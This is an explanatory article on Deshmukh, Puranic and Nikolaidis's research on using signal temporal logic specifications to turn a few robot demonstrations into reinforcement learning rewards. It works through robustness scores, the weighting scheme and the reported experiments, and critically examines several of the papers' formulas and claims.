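# Jyotirmoy Deshmukh's work on learning from demonstrations and reward design with signal temporal logic

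## What does signal temporal logic add to learning from demonstrations?

Learning from demonstrations (LfD) is a family of methods for teaching a robot a task from recorded examples instead of programming it by hand. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language engineers use to state requirements on how measured quantities change over time, such as that a speed stays under a limit or a vehicle stops within four seconds. Since 2020, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), has worked with Aniruddh Puranic and Stefanos Nikolaidis on combining the two. A person shows the robot a task a few times, not necessarily well, and writes some requirements in STL. A program scores each demonstration against the requirements, and the scores become the reward from which the robot learns.

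Deshmukh received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2010 and was a principal research engineer at Toyota before joining USC, according to the notice for his talk *Safe Autonomy through Neuro-symbolic AI and Statistical Reasoning* (2025). USC's *Faculty Directory* lists him and Nikolaidis as associate professors. Puranic was their doctoral student, and *Showing robots how to drive a car* (Dawson, 2020) traces the idea of using signal temporal logic to learn from demonstrations to Puranic, after a hands-on robotics class with Nikolaidis. The founding paper, *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2021), by Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, comes from the November 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. A separate journal paper on stochastic and continuous domains followed in 2021, according to the *Publications* list of Deshmukh's research group, CPS-VIDA.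 Two extensions, PeGLearn and AL-STL, came out in 2023. Puranic's dissertation, *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations* (2024), brings this work together.

### Why not demonstrations alone, or a reward written by hand?

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state (its position, for example), takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the largest total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the reward depends only on a single state or step. A requirement like "visit the loading bay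 first, then the charger" is hard to express this way, because the robot's present position does not show whether it has already been to the loading bay.

A robot can learn from demonstrations in two ways. Behaviour cloning fits a mapping from the recorded states to the recorded actions, so that the robot copies what its teacher did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning then uses that function to train a policy.

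Puranic and colleagues think both approaches rely too heavily on the recordings. Puranic told Dawson that "a human cannot possibly demonstrate everything that a robot needs to know." A demonstration covers one starting position and one set of disturbances, so a policy learned from it may do something unsafe when either changes. Teachers differ in skill, and the field has few measures for telling a good demonstration from a poor one. A recording also contains no explicit safety limits, so it doesn't show whether a driver who keeps two metres from the kerb is obeying a rule or following a habit. Demonstrations are also expensive, and Puranic adds that many methods make the scarcity worse by throwing away imperfect ones or treating them as outliers among a majority of optimal ones.

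Dawson's article illustrates the hoped-for improvement with a driver who skips a stop sign but brakes in time to avoid a crash. The system would rank this demonstration below a good driver's, but the robot would still learn from the braking. The algorithm in the founding paper, by Puranic and colleagues, does slightly less than this. When a demonstration breaks a safety rule, the algorithm penalises the states that violate the rule and gives all the others a reward of zero, so the braking is not penalised but is not rewarded either.

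The alternative is to write the reward function by hand, which takes expert knowledge, and even experts struggle when a task has several goals or goals in sequence. It also invites reward hacking, where the learner finds behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh give an example in their 2019 conference paper, *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*. In the cart-pole problem, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The usual reward is 1 for each time step in which the pole leans at most 12 degrees and the cart stays within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. Policies trained on this reward typically let the cart drift slowly, because the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, before the cart leaves the permitted range. Tighter limits would rule out the drift, but so few states would then earn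 a positive reward that training would take a long time. The consequences could be worse on a real machine. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) call the behaviour that comes from exploited rewards undesirable at best and critically dangerous at worst.

### Formulas with a margin

The smallest unit of an STL formula is a predicate, f(x(t)) > 0. Here x(t) is the recorded state and action at time t, and f turns that record into a number. "Speed below 30" becomes 30 − speed > 0. The words *not*, *and* and *or* combine predicates, and three operators place them in time, each over an interval I = [a, b] counted from the present moment:

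- G_I φ ("always"): φ holds at every moment in the interval.
- F_I φ ("eventually"): φ holds at one moment in the interval at least.
- φ U_I ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some moment in the interval, and φ holds at every moment before that.

Earlier work on teaching robots with logic had used linear temporal logic (LTL), an older, related logic. Deshmukh told Dawson that he preferred STL because he finds LTL "a bit cumbersome" for robots and self-driving cars, which depend on timing. LTL formulas use only variables that are true or false at each step, so somebody must first convert a measured distance into true-or-false values. STL formulas use physical signals such as distance directly, so they can also measure by how much a trajectory passes or fails.

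That margin is called the robustness, written ρ. It is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when the trajectory violates it. The LfD papers compute it by the original rules, starting from the predicates and working outwards.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x(t)) > 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
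| G_I φ | the minimum of ρ(φ) over the interval |
| F_I φ | the maximum of ρ(φ) over the interval |
| φ U_I ψ | the maximum, over moments t₁ in the interval, of the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t₁ and the minimum of ρ(φ) before t₁ |

A requirement that joins two parts with "and" is only as robust as its weaker part. "Always" joins a condition at every time step with "and", so its score is the condition's lowest score at any step. Puranic counts a score of exactly zero, the borderline case, as satisfying the requirement.

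Both the founding paper and the dissertation illustrate the idea on a six-by-six grid. Two demonstrations run from a start cell to a goal cell, one through the red, forbidden cells and the other around them. In the dissertation's wording, the specifications are F[0,9](distance to goal < 1), or "reach the goal within nine steps", and G[0,9](distance to nearest red cell ≥ 1), or "stay off the red cells". Distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves.

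Puranic and colleagues list the cells of the path that crosses red as (4,0), (4,1), (4,2), (3,2), (2,2), (1,2), (0,2), (0,3) and the goal, (0,4). The distance to the goal falls from 8 to 0 in steps of 1. The predicate "distance < 1" is written as 1 − distance > 0, so its value rises from −7 to 1 along the path. F takes the maximum, so the path scores 1 for reaching the goal. The other path also ends at the goal, so it scores 1 too.

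For the second specification the value at each cell is the distance to red minus 1. On a red cell that is 0 − 1 = −1, and since G takes the minimum, the crossing path scores −1 whatever happens on its remaining cells. The path around never touches red, so its distance is at least 1 throughout and its score is 0 or better. (The founding paper puts that distance above 0 and the dissertation above 1, which on a grid means at least 2 and a score of at least 1.)

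The two demonstrations score the same on arrival alone, so a reward based only on the final cell could not distinguish them. The second formula gives them different scores because it evaluates the whole route, and nobody had to label either demonstration as good or bad. A reward computed from such a score is therefore non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the trajectory's history and not only on the present state.

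### One bad moment

In the grid example, a path that enters one red cell and a path that crosses four both score −1, because a distance cannot fall below zero. Safe paths that differ greatly can also get the same score. In *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, Ahmad (2026) compares two robots that must stay more than 1 unit from an obstacle. One stays 1.01 units away for the entire run, and the other stays 5 units away except for a single moment at 1.01. Both score 0.01, because the worst moment determines the score of a G formula.

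Ahmad favours the arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, an averaging measure that Mehdipour and colleagues introduced in 2019. Suppose a G formula has the values r₁ to r_N at its N moments. If all are positive, the score is the geometric mean of the numbers 1 + rᵢ, minus 1. Otherwise the positive values count as zero and the score is the ordinary average over all N moments. The score has the same sign as the min-max score, so the same trajectories pass, but its size can differ. The measure requires predicates rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Ignoring that step, a nine-cell path with one red cell would score −1/9, and one with four red cells would score −4/9.

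This ranks bad trajectories more finely and gives an optimiser a smoother slope to follow, but it also reduces the weight of brief violations. A single collision in a run of a thousand steps would score −0.001, which other scores could easily outweigh if a reward added them together. The minimum is crude, but it has an advantage for a rule that a robot must not break even once.

### Rewards from formulas alone

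Robustness can serve as a reward without any demonstrations, and Deshmukh tried that first. Other groups had already used STL scores in reinforcement learning, but Balakrishnan and Deshmukh saw a weakness in using the standard definition of robustness as a reward. It gives the complete trajectory a single score that applies equally to every state in the episode, so the learner can't easily tell which actions earned it.

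Their remedy was to score a short window. Take a requirement of the form Gφ. The program records a stretch of the trajectory, from step i to step j, and for each moment t in that stretch it computes the robustness of the inner formula φ on the part from t to j. That number is the reward for the state at t:

r_t = ρ(φ, x[t : j], t)

The calculation doesn't need the outer G ("always") operator, because a reward based on φ at every step already encourages the learner to satisfy φ at every step. Each step's reward now depends on what happens in a short window after it, so the learner only has to wait for that window to fill.

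For the cart-pole, the pair replaced the usual reward with the formula G(F(|speed| < 0.01) ∧ (|angle| < 2°) ∧ (|position| < 0.5)), where ∧ means *and*. The cart may move, but it must eventually come nearly to rest, which is a direct way to specify no drift. The window was 15 steps. In this experiment they used sums and products instead of min and max, which kept the scores between 0 and 1. They then trained two copies of the same learning algorithm, with the same settings, one on each reward. The copy with the STL reward kept the pole up for longer from early in training, in episodes of at most 500 steps. The comparison is fair because time upright means the same for both. However, the published curves show duration and reward, not the drift that motivated the formula.

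In the second test, a simulated quadrotor drone had to fly to a random goal point under direct motor control. The comparison reward, taken from earlier work, was a weighted sum of four errors, with coefficients (0.004 for position, 0.0002 for orientation and so on) that had evidently been tuned. The STL version required the drone to get within 5 centimetres of the goal within 5 seconds while turning no faster than 5 degrees per second. With min-max scoring and a window of 100 steps, the STL learner improved faster and reached a higher normalised reward.

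This result is weaker evidence than the cart-pole result. The two reward functions have very different scales, so the curves show each learner's progress on its own reward, and a higher curve need not mean a better flight. The 100-step window is also short. At 200 simulation steps per second, it lasts half a second, a tenth of the formula's five-second deadline. The score can reflect how near the drone came to the goal in that time, but not whether it would arrive by the deadline.

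Balakrishnan and Deshmukh also acknowledge that variables on larger scales dominate the robustness and that training can become erratic. Puranic gives the example of a car with a margin of up to 60 for its speed requirement and 1.6 for its steering requirement, and he maps such scores to a common range before adding them. *HPRS*, a later paper on reward shaping, argues that any reward that depends on a sequence of steps, whether a window or the whole trajectory, arrives late and makes it unclear which action earned it.

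Demonstrations help the robot find a path that satisfies the formula. Many paths satisfy "Reach the goal within nine steps and stay off red", and the formula doesn't single one out, so a robot without demonstrations has to find one by chance. Deriving a policy directly from the specifications takes a lot of computation, which Puranic gives as his reason for using demonstrations. He uses the specifications to tell the robot "what to do", and the demonstrations and their scores to tell it "how to do it". On the grid, the robot can learn a working route from the path around red and a cell to avoid from the path that crosses it.

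A drawback of the formulas is that somebody has to write them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this knowledge engineering as a motive for methods that infer their guidance from data or feedback. It is also somewhat at odds with the project's own pitch. Puranic told Dawson that most people lack the programming knowledge to state explicitly what a robot needs to do, yet his method requires such a statement, in temporal logic. The dissertation assumes that the specifications match the task. If they do not, the program will rank the demonstrations wrongly. However, a person can at least read a one-line formula and spot the mistake, which is seldom possible with a reward function inferred by IRL.

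## How are demonstrations and specifications turned into a reward?

LfD-STL, the basic framework in this work, uses fixed formulas to compute a reward from a few demonstrations, a list of STL specifications and the user's priorities among them. IRL typically has to solve the decision problem again in every round of its search for a reward function. Puranic describes his method as "more of a heuristic solution", but it takes little computation, and a person can trace a reward value back to the demonstration and specifications that produced it.

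The framework needs at least one demonstration that satisfies all the specifications, even if clumsily, and assumes that the robot can observe its full state. The scoring uses only the recorded states, not the actions.

### From priorities to weights

Hard specifications concern safety and usually have the form Gφ. For example, a robot must always stay inside its workspace or keep its joint speeds within a certain range. Soft specifications concern success and performance, and the user may accept trade-offs among them. In Puranic's grid-world experiments, even "reach the goal" is soft.

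The user arranges the specifications in a directed graph without cycles, where each arrow runs from a more important specification to a less important one. Puranic's motivating example is two drivers who both want to arrive but rank the rules differently. One stays well below the speed limit and far from the car in front, while the other speeds and overtakes. Whatever the user's preferences, a path of arrows typically runs from every hard specification to every soft one.

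The ancestors of a specification are all those from which a path of arrows leads to it. Its weight is

w(φ) = number of specifications − number of ancestors of φ

In a chain of three specifications, avoiding obstacles might come first, reaching the goal second and being quick third. The first has no ancestors, the second has one and the third has two, so their weights are 3, 2 and 1. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Puranic allows either linear scaling, which gives 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167, or the softmax function, which replaces each weight w with e^w and divides by the total, giving about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With softmax, each step down the chain divides the weight by e, about 2.7, so the hard specification, avoiding obstacles, dominates. In the AL-STL paper, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis justify softmax by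 citing earlier findings that differences in performance between trajectories follow an exponential form.

One of the five specifications in the dissertation's example graph has no arrows. Because it has no ancestors, the weight formula gives it the maximum weight of 5, the same as the specification at the top. If a user forgets to connect a minor preference to the graph, it will count as much as the most important safety rule.

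### From weights to a score

The program computes the demonstration's robustness for each specification and rescales it to a common range from −Δ to Δ, using either tanh or a piecewise linear function. This requires the user to know in advance how large each robustness value can get. The demonstration's score is the weighted sum of the rescaled values.

Suppose that Δ is 1 and that a demonstration has robustness 0.5 for avoiding obstacles, 0.8 for reaching the goal and 0.2 for being quick. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented; the formulas are Puranic's.) Its score is

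0.665 × 0.5 + 0.245 × 0.8 + 0.090 × 0.2 ≈ 0.546

Puranic's formula for the third specification, "reach the goal as fast as possible", is F[0,T](t ≤ T_goal), where T is the length of the demonstration and T_goal is the time allowed. Every demonstration satisfies this formula, however slow it is, because t is 0 at the first step and F ("eventually") requires the condition to hold at only one moment. His experiments do separate slow demonstrations from fast ones, so the software presumably computes something other than the printed formula. The AL-STL paper uses G(t < T) with a fixed limit T, which does measure how much time was left.

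Next, the program labels a demonstration good if it satisfies every specification, hard and soft, and bad if it violates at least one hard specification. A demonstration that avoids all obstacles but stops halfway to the goal is neither. Puranic's grid experiments include such an "incomplete" demonstration, but he gives no separate reward formula for it. In his driving experiment, he counts six of the eight demonstrations as good even though four were slow, so in practice the label seems to depend only on the hard specifications. If the program treats an incomplete demonstration as good and the demonstration's score is positive, the reward will rise towards the place where the teacher stopped.

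### From a score to a reward for each state

For a good demonstration with L states and score r, the l-th state gets the reward

(l/L) × r

For a good demonstration, the reward rises in equal steps and reaches the full score at the last state, which encourages the robot to follow the path. For a bad demonstration, each violating state receives the full score, which should be negative, as a penalty. Puranic leaves the other states at zero because they may also lie on a good path.

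This works for rules about single moments, such as "stay off the red cells". Puranic also counts some recurring duties as hard requirements, such as a patrolling robot's duty to keep returning to a region. A robot that stays away too long breaks this rule, but no single state is the violation, so it is unclear which state to penalize.

The program combines the demonstrations by ranking them by score, with the worst at rank 1, and multiplying each one's rewards by its rank. It then adds the results state by state and normalises the total. For example, A is the good demonstration from above, with five states. B is a bad one that differs only in its robustness for avoiding obstacles, which is −0.8 instead of 0.5 because it crosses one obstacle cell. B's score is about −0.318. The sum before normalisation is as follows.

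| Cell | Reward from A | Reward from B | 2 × A + 1 × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.109 | 0 | 0.219 |
| A's second cell | 0.219 | 0 | 0.437 |
| A's third cell | 0.328 | 0 | 0.656 |
| A's fourth cell | 0.437 | 0 | 0.874 |
| Goal | 0.546 | 0 | 1.093 |
| Obstacle crossed by B | 0 | −0.318 | −0.318 |

The ranks give the best demonstrations more influence, as intended, but they can also penalize a milder violation more than a worse one. For example, if two bad demonstrations score −0.8 and −0.5, the worse one has rank 1 and contributes −0.8, while the milder one has rank 2 and contributes −1.0.

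The rewards in the table may also give the robot a reason to delay. If the episode ends at the goal, a robot that moves back and forth between A's third and fourth cells collects about 0.76 per step and can still finish later, so with little discounting it gains by delaying. Puranic writes that the procedure encourages the robot to satisfy the specifications quickly, but these formulas alone don't ensure that. The problem disappears if the episode continues after the robot reaches the goal, since the goal cell has the highest reward, or if the normalisation shifts all rewards below zero. Puranic gives reaching the goal as an example of what ends an episode, and doesn't specify the normalisation. A standard remedy is potential-based reward shaping, which rewards the robot for the change in value from one state to the next, so the robot loses by going back what it gained by going forward.

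### Can a bad demonstration get a positive score?

The dissertation states that a bad demonstration will have a negative score, and that good demonstrations always rank above bad ones. Neither follows from the formulas. Let a third demonstration, C, violate the obstacle rule slightly but do very well otherwise, with robustness values of −0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Its score is

0.665 × (−0.2) + 0.245 × 0.9 + 0.090 × 0.9 ≈ +0.17

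The authors do not report such a case, but it follows from their formulas. C would rank above a cautious good demonstration with 0.1 on all three specifications, which scores 0.1. The rule for bad demonstrations would also assign C's positive score to the violating state, so the obstacle cell would attract the robot. When C is added to A and B, it has rank 2 and its obstacle cell gets a reward of about +0.34, slightly more than the start cell. If B and C hit the same cell, B's penalty and C's bonus nearly cancel.

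With soft values of 0.9, the score turns negative only when the obstacle value falls below about −0.45. Whether real violations reach that value depends on how robustness is scaled. On a grid, entering an obstacle cell gives a raw robustness of −1. Applying tanh turns this into −0.76, which is enough to make the score negative whatever the soft values are. Dividing by a largest possible margin of five cells turns it into −0.2, which isn't enough. Small violations arise easily in continuous spaces. Puranic's driving task requires the car to stay 3 units away from obstacles, so a car that gets as close as 2.8 units has a raw robustness of only −0.2.

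A second hard specification can make this problem worse. Suppose "stay on the road" is added alongside "avoid obstacles" at the top of the graph, above the two soft specifications. The softmax weights become about 0.458 for each hard specification, 0.062 for the goal and 0.023 for speed. A demonstration that stays well on the road (0.9) and matches C on the other three specifications now scores about +0.40, because obeying one safety rule offsets breaking the other.

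Puranic anticipates that a bad demonstration may rank above a good one. He argues that training will correct the error, because the learning algorithm also scores the robot's own path against the hard specifications during training. This relies on the training procedure rather than the reward. A simpler safeguard would be to score each bad demonstration only by its worst violation of a hard specification, so that its score is negative by definition.

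### Worlds with chance in them

The first version of the framework worked only in discrete spaces, according to Puranic's project page, *LfD with STL*. The 2021 journal paper by Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains*, extended it to stochastic and continuous domains. The dissertation describes the full method.

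In a stochastic world the robot doesn't always do what it intends. In the simplest model, it carries out the chosen action with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random. A demonstration with L states has L − 1 transitions, so a robot that copies its actions stays on the path with probability (1 − p)^(L−1). The program divides the score by this probability:

r̂ = r / (1 − p)^(L−1)

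The correction raises the reward for a good path more when the robot is less likely to stay on it. With p = 0.2, demonstration A's score rises from 0.546 to 0.546 / 0.41 ≈ 1.33. But the correction grows exponentially with the demonstration's length, so a ten-state demonstration with the same original score would get about 4.07, three times as much as A, even though the user asked for speed. The ranking uses the original scores, so it does not offset this. In the experiments, Puranic caps the reward at a large value.

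Each state on a good path now gets (1 − p) × (l/L) × r̂. Each state the robot could have reached by taking another action from the preceding state gets a smaller share, equal to the observed state's reward multiplied by p/(N − 1). The dissertation defines N as the number of actions other than the chosen one.

That definition does not fit the formula. On a grid with four moves, three remain, so each should have probability p/3, but with N = 3 the formula gives p/2. At p = 0.2, the probabilities would add up to 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.1. With only two actions, the formula would divide by zero. It works if N is the total number of actions, so the mistake is probably in the definition. If the software followed the printed definition, each remaining move on a four-move grid would be 1.5 times as likely as it should be.

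Even with the right N, the spreading can reward the wrong states. With p = 0.2, A's third cell gets 0.64 and each of its neighbours gets about 0.04, even if that neighbour is an obstacle. Bad demonstrations likewise penalise safe cells next to a violation. Puranic acknowledges both errors and again relies on the training procedure to correct them, but says more demonstrations would also help.

All of this requires a value for p, which isn't given for a real robot. Puranic suggests two ways to estimate it. The program could ask the user after each state or segment whether it went as intended, and count the negative answers. Alternatively, an agent could try to retrace the demonstration while the program counts how often the agent enters states the teacher never visited.

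### Continuous spaces

Two drivers almost never pass through exactly the same position at the same speed, so rewarding only the recorded states would leave nearly all of the state space without a reward. The program therefore draws random samples from a Gaussian distribution around each recorded state, 20 per state in the driving experiment, and treats them as the neighbouring states. A sample's reward decreases with its distance from the recorded state, measured in units of the assumed noise.

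This only roughly approximates the states a car can reach. The distribution has the same spread in every direction, so as many samples fall beside the car as ahead of it, although a car cannot slide sideways. The spread is also the same number of units in heading as in position, unless the two are rescaled first.

This step leaves most of the state space without a reward, so a neural network or a Gaussian process (a statistical method for interpolating between data points) learns to predict the reward of any state from the rank-weighted samples. This changes how demonstrations combine, because a grid cell that five good demonstrations visit collects five rewards, while a regression fitted to five nearby samples predicts roughly their average.

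In the driving experiment, the network received the car's position and a label marking it as an obstacle, the goal, ordinary road or outside the permitted area. Puranic reports that the predicted rewards closely matched these features of the map. The labels make this less surprising, since the network didn't have to infer the obstacles' locations from the demonstrations. A robot using the same reward would need a perception system to supply the labels.

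### In what sense is the reward non-Markovian?

The founding paper's abstract presents "non-Markovian rewards" as a benefit of temporal logic. In the AL-STL paper, Puranic and colleagues contrast their rewards with IRL rewards, which they call inherently Markovian. They also note that other non-Markovian methods have to enlarge the robot's state space, while theirs does not.

In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) enlarge the state because a robot's current position isn't always enough to determine its best action. Suppose a robot at x = 2 must enter the region x > 3 before a deadline. With one step left it should head straight there, but with plenty of time it may do better to go elsewhere first, so the best action also depends on the time left. For nested requirements, such as "reach the region and then stay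 there for τ steps", it depends on where the robot has just been as well. They therefore redefine the state as the last τ positions. On a grid with 25 cells and τ = 5, that allows up to 25⁵, or almost 10 million, combinations, though the robot's limited moves rule out most of them.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, replace this history with a more compact memory. They translate the formula into an automaton, a set of locations with rules for moving between them, and add its current locations and clock readings to the robot's state. They warn that without some such memory, history-dependent rewards can cause instability or even divergence in Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that the LfD-STL experiments also use. Scoring the trajectory at intermediate points does not solve the problem either, according to *Accelerated Learning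 with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025).

Bozkurt and colleagues define a reward as Markovian if it depends only on the last observed state and the time spent there. The reward that LfD-STL stores meets this definition. It is either one number per grid cell or a fitted function from a state (or a state and an action) to a number. Puranic calls it a "state-based reward function" in a later chapter. The numbers are computed from scores that depend on whole trajectories, but once they are stored, the robot gets the same reward in a cell regardless of how it got there.

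This lets the method work without a larger state space, but it also limits what the reward can express. Suppose that a single corridor leads to both the loading bay and the charger, which the robot must visit in that order. A good demonstration passes through the corridor twice, first with a low value of l/L and later with a higher one. The stored reward has only one number per corridor cell, so it cannot favour moving towards the bay the first time and towards the charger the second.

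Puranic handles sequences of goals outside the reward. For each possible order of the goals, the program trains one policy per leg of the journey and joins them end to end, then keeps the joined policy with the highest robustness on the soft specifications. The policy the robot is currently following serves as its memory of what it has already done. If the user prescribes the order of the goals, the program has only one order to try. Otherwise, k goals have k! possible orders, which is 2 for two goals and 120 for five.

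## Does the robot learn safe behaviour from fewer demonstrations?

After LfD-STL computes a reward, the robot still has to find a policy by trial and error. Puranic mostly uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. Much of the method's safety depends on two changes he makes to the training.

### Two changes to training

At every step, the program computes the robustness of the robot's path so far in the episode for each hard specification. It adds the sum of these values to the reward for that step. It ends the episode as soon as the path violates a hard specification.

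Both changes fill gaps in the stored reward. A demonstration penalises an obstacle only if the teacher hit it, so other obstacles usually have a stored reward of zero. The robot still discovers them during training, because the path's robustness turns negative there and the episode ends.

Puranic writes that the changes lead to "faster and possibly safer" learning. "Possibly" is the right word because the robot still has to break a rule before the program reacts. Ending the episode limits the robot to one violation per episode, but training takes thousands of episodes. Violations are harmless in a simulator, but Puranic recommends the changes especially for robots that could damage themselves or hurt people, where even the first violation matters.

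Also, ending the episode deters the robot from crashing only if it would otherwise have gone on to earn reward. If the normalisation makes all rewards negative, which would stop the dawdling described earlier, the robot can avoid further losses by crashing. The crash penalty would then have to exceed the total the robot would lose over the rest of the journey.

### Does the added term change the best policy?

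In 2020, Puranic and colleagues wrote that the added robustness term behaves like potential-based reward shaping and therefore preserves the optimal policy. This claim doesn't hold in general, and the dissertation says only that the term "behaves similar to" such shaping.

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from state s to state s', where Φ(s) is the value given to s. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving an amount that depends only on the first and last states, so if Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, every policy gains or loses the same amount. LfD-STL adds the robustness itself rather than a difference, so its terms don't cancel.

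A small calculation, which is not in the papers, illustrates the consequence. Suppose that a safe path earns a bonus of 0.5 per step, that reaching the goal earns at most 1 and ends the episode, and that the other rewards are negligible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that loiters safely forever collects 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, while one that reaches the goal in eight steps collects about 4.8, including the goal reward. With γ = 0.8, which Puranic used for his stochastic grids, loitering still collects more, about 2.5 compared with 2.3. Under true potential-based shaping with a potential of Φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, each step of loitering would instead add 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005.

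The dissertation also contains a proof that adding a constant c to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ). The proof holds when rewards continue forever, but not when reaching the goal ends the episode, because the robot then stops collecting c.

The policies Puranic reports reached their goals, so loitering evidently did not ruin those experiments. One likely reason is that the obstacle rule on the grids gives zero robustness to any path that has passed directly beside an obstacle, so the bonus soon disappears on a small, cluttered map. An open space with wide safety margins would be a harder test.

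The added term also depends on history. For an "always" rule, it equals the smallest margin so far, so two robots in the same cell can receive different bonuses. This makes the training reward non-Markovian, although the stored reward is Markovian, and the robot's state doesn't record the smallest margin. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that Q-learning may become unstable in this situation.

### Several goals

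For a task with several goals, the program uses this modified algorithm to train the policy for each leg of the journey, then compares the possible orders as described earlier. In Puranic's pseudocode, the program trains every leg of every order afresh, which means 4 training runs for two goals and 600 for five. Only 25 of the legs for five goals are different, so storing and reusing each leg's policy would cut the number of training runs from 600 to 25.

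Puranic tested the procedure on grids with two goals that the robot could visit in either order. The 5×5 grid had three demonstrations, one of them bad, and the 7×7 grid had two, both safe but slower than necessary. On the 7×7 grid, the program combined parts of both demonstrations into a policy that visited the top-right goal and then the bottom-right one by the shortest safe route.

### From grid worlds to a simulated car

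The single-goal grids ranged from 4×4 to 15×15 cells, with obstacles placed at random. Users gave demonstrations by clicking on cells in a simple game. For the 5×5 grid, one user gave a good demonstration and one that hit an obstacle. The 7×7 and 10×10 grids had four demonstrations each: two good, one bad and one incomplete. With these few demonstrations, the method learned policies that satisfied all the specifications from the given starting cell, but it still needed 3,000 to 10,000 episodes of Q-learning.

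In the stochastic version, the robot's chosen move failed 20% of the time. With four demonstrations from one user, the policy reached the goal in about 81% of 100 trials. A route between opposite corners of a 5×5 grid takes at least eight moves, and all eight succeed only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so a policy that reaches the goal in 81% of trials must recover from most slips. But Puranic doesn't say how many of the failed trials ended in an obstacle and how many ran out of time, which we would need to know to support a claim about safety.

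FrozenLake, a standard test from the OpenAI Gym collection, is a grid with holes that the robot must avoid. The demonstrations came from Q-learning programs with different settings rather than from people. On the 8×8 version, Puranic computed a reward from five demonstrations on one map, then moved the holes to make three new maps and trained the robot on them with the same reward. The robot found a route to the goal on all three. The reward contained no information about where the new holes were, so this success probably depended largely on the checks during training. The robot also needed less exploration than it did using standard Q-learning with a hand-written reward.

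In Mountain Car, a car must reach a flag on a hill. Puranic divided the continuous state space into a 50×50 grid and used two optimal demonstrations, again from Q-learning. The car needed fewer steps in training than with standard Q-learning. Its worst average was better than the standard method's best, although its results varied more. This experiment does not test safety, because its only specification is to reach the flag. With no hard specification, neither change to training has any effect. Under the printed formula, F(distance to flag ≤ 0), a successful demonstration gets a robustness of exactly zero, which would make all its rewards zero, so the software presumably computed something else.

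The car experiment, in a continuous space, is the most realistic of the set. Users drove a simulated car with either a keyboard or a steering wheel and pedals, in an area of 30 by 25 units. They had to reach a goal while staying on the road and at least 3 units from any pothole or obstacle. All eight demonstrations reached the goal, but one went through a pothole and another left the road. Puranic reports the scores, the resulting reward map and a neural network's approximation of that map. He does not report a policy trained on this reward, so the experiment shows that the method can produce a plausible reward in a continuous space, but not that a car can learn to drive safely from it.

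### Three demonstrations against seventy

The main evidence that the robot learns from fewer demonstrations is a comparison with maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE-IRL), which looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations while otherwise leaving the policy as random as possible. Puranic gives the following figures for the number of demonstrations and the average running time.

| Task | Demonstrations, LfD-STL | Demonstrations, MCE-IRL | Time, LfD-STL | Time, MCE-IRL |
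|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid | 3 | 70 | 2.62 s | 3.77 s |
| 7×7 grid | 5 | 150 | 2.74 s | 6.81 s |
| FrozenLake 4×4 | 4 | 150 | 2.81 s | 3.96 s |
| FrozenLake 8×8 | 5 | 800 | 3.11 s | 13.18 s |
| Mountain Car | 2–3 | 10–20 | 2.95 s | over 60 s |

Nikolaidis spoke of "an order of magnitude difference" in an article on Robohub. In the table, MCE-IRL needs about 5 times as many demonstrations as LfD-STL on Mountain Car and 160 times as many on the larger FrozenLake map. When the environment involves chance, MCE-IRL needs even more, around 300 on the 5×5 grid and over 1,000 on FrozenLake 8×8. MCE-IRL's demonstrations were also all nearly optimal, while LfD-STL's varied in quality.

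However, LfD-STL receives much more information than MCE-IRL because it also gets the specifications. Evaluating "stay at least one cell from the nearest obstacle", for example, requires the location of every obstacle. MCE-IRL has to infer those locations from the cells that demonstrators never enter, but demonstrators may also skip a cell because it is out of the way. MCE-IRL therefore needs demonstrations that cover the whole map. Puranic notes that it also depends on suitable features, the descriptions of each state that it receives as input. Giving it the distance to the nearest obstacle as a feature would have narrowed the gap in information.

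The measure of success also favours LfD-STL. On the 5×5 grid, Puranic compares both results with a hand-written "ground truth" reward of 2 at the goal, 0 at the two cells to avoid and 1 everywhere else. LfD-STL's specifications already express almost the same thing, since they require the robot to reach the goal and avoid those cells. Puranic gives no numerical threshold for when a method has recovered the reward. He also writes that MCE-IRL needs 60 or more demonstrations on this grid, while his table lists 70.

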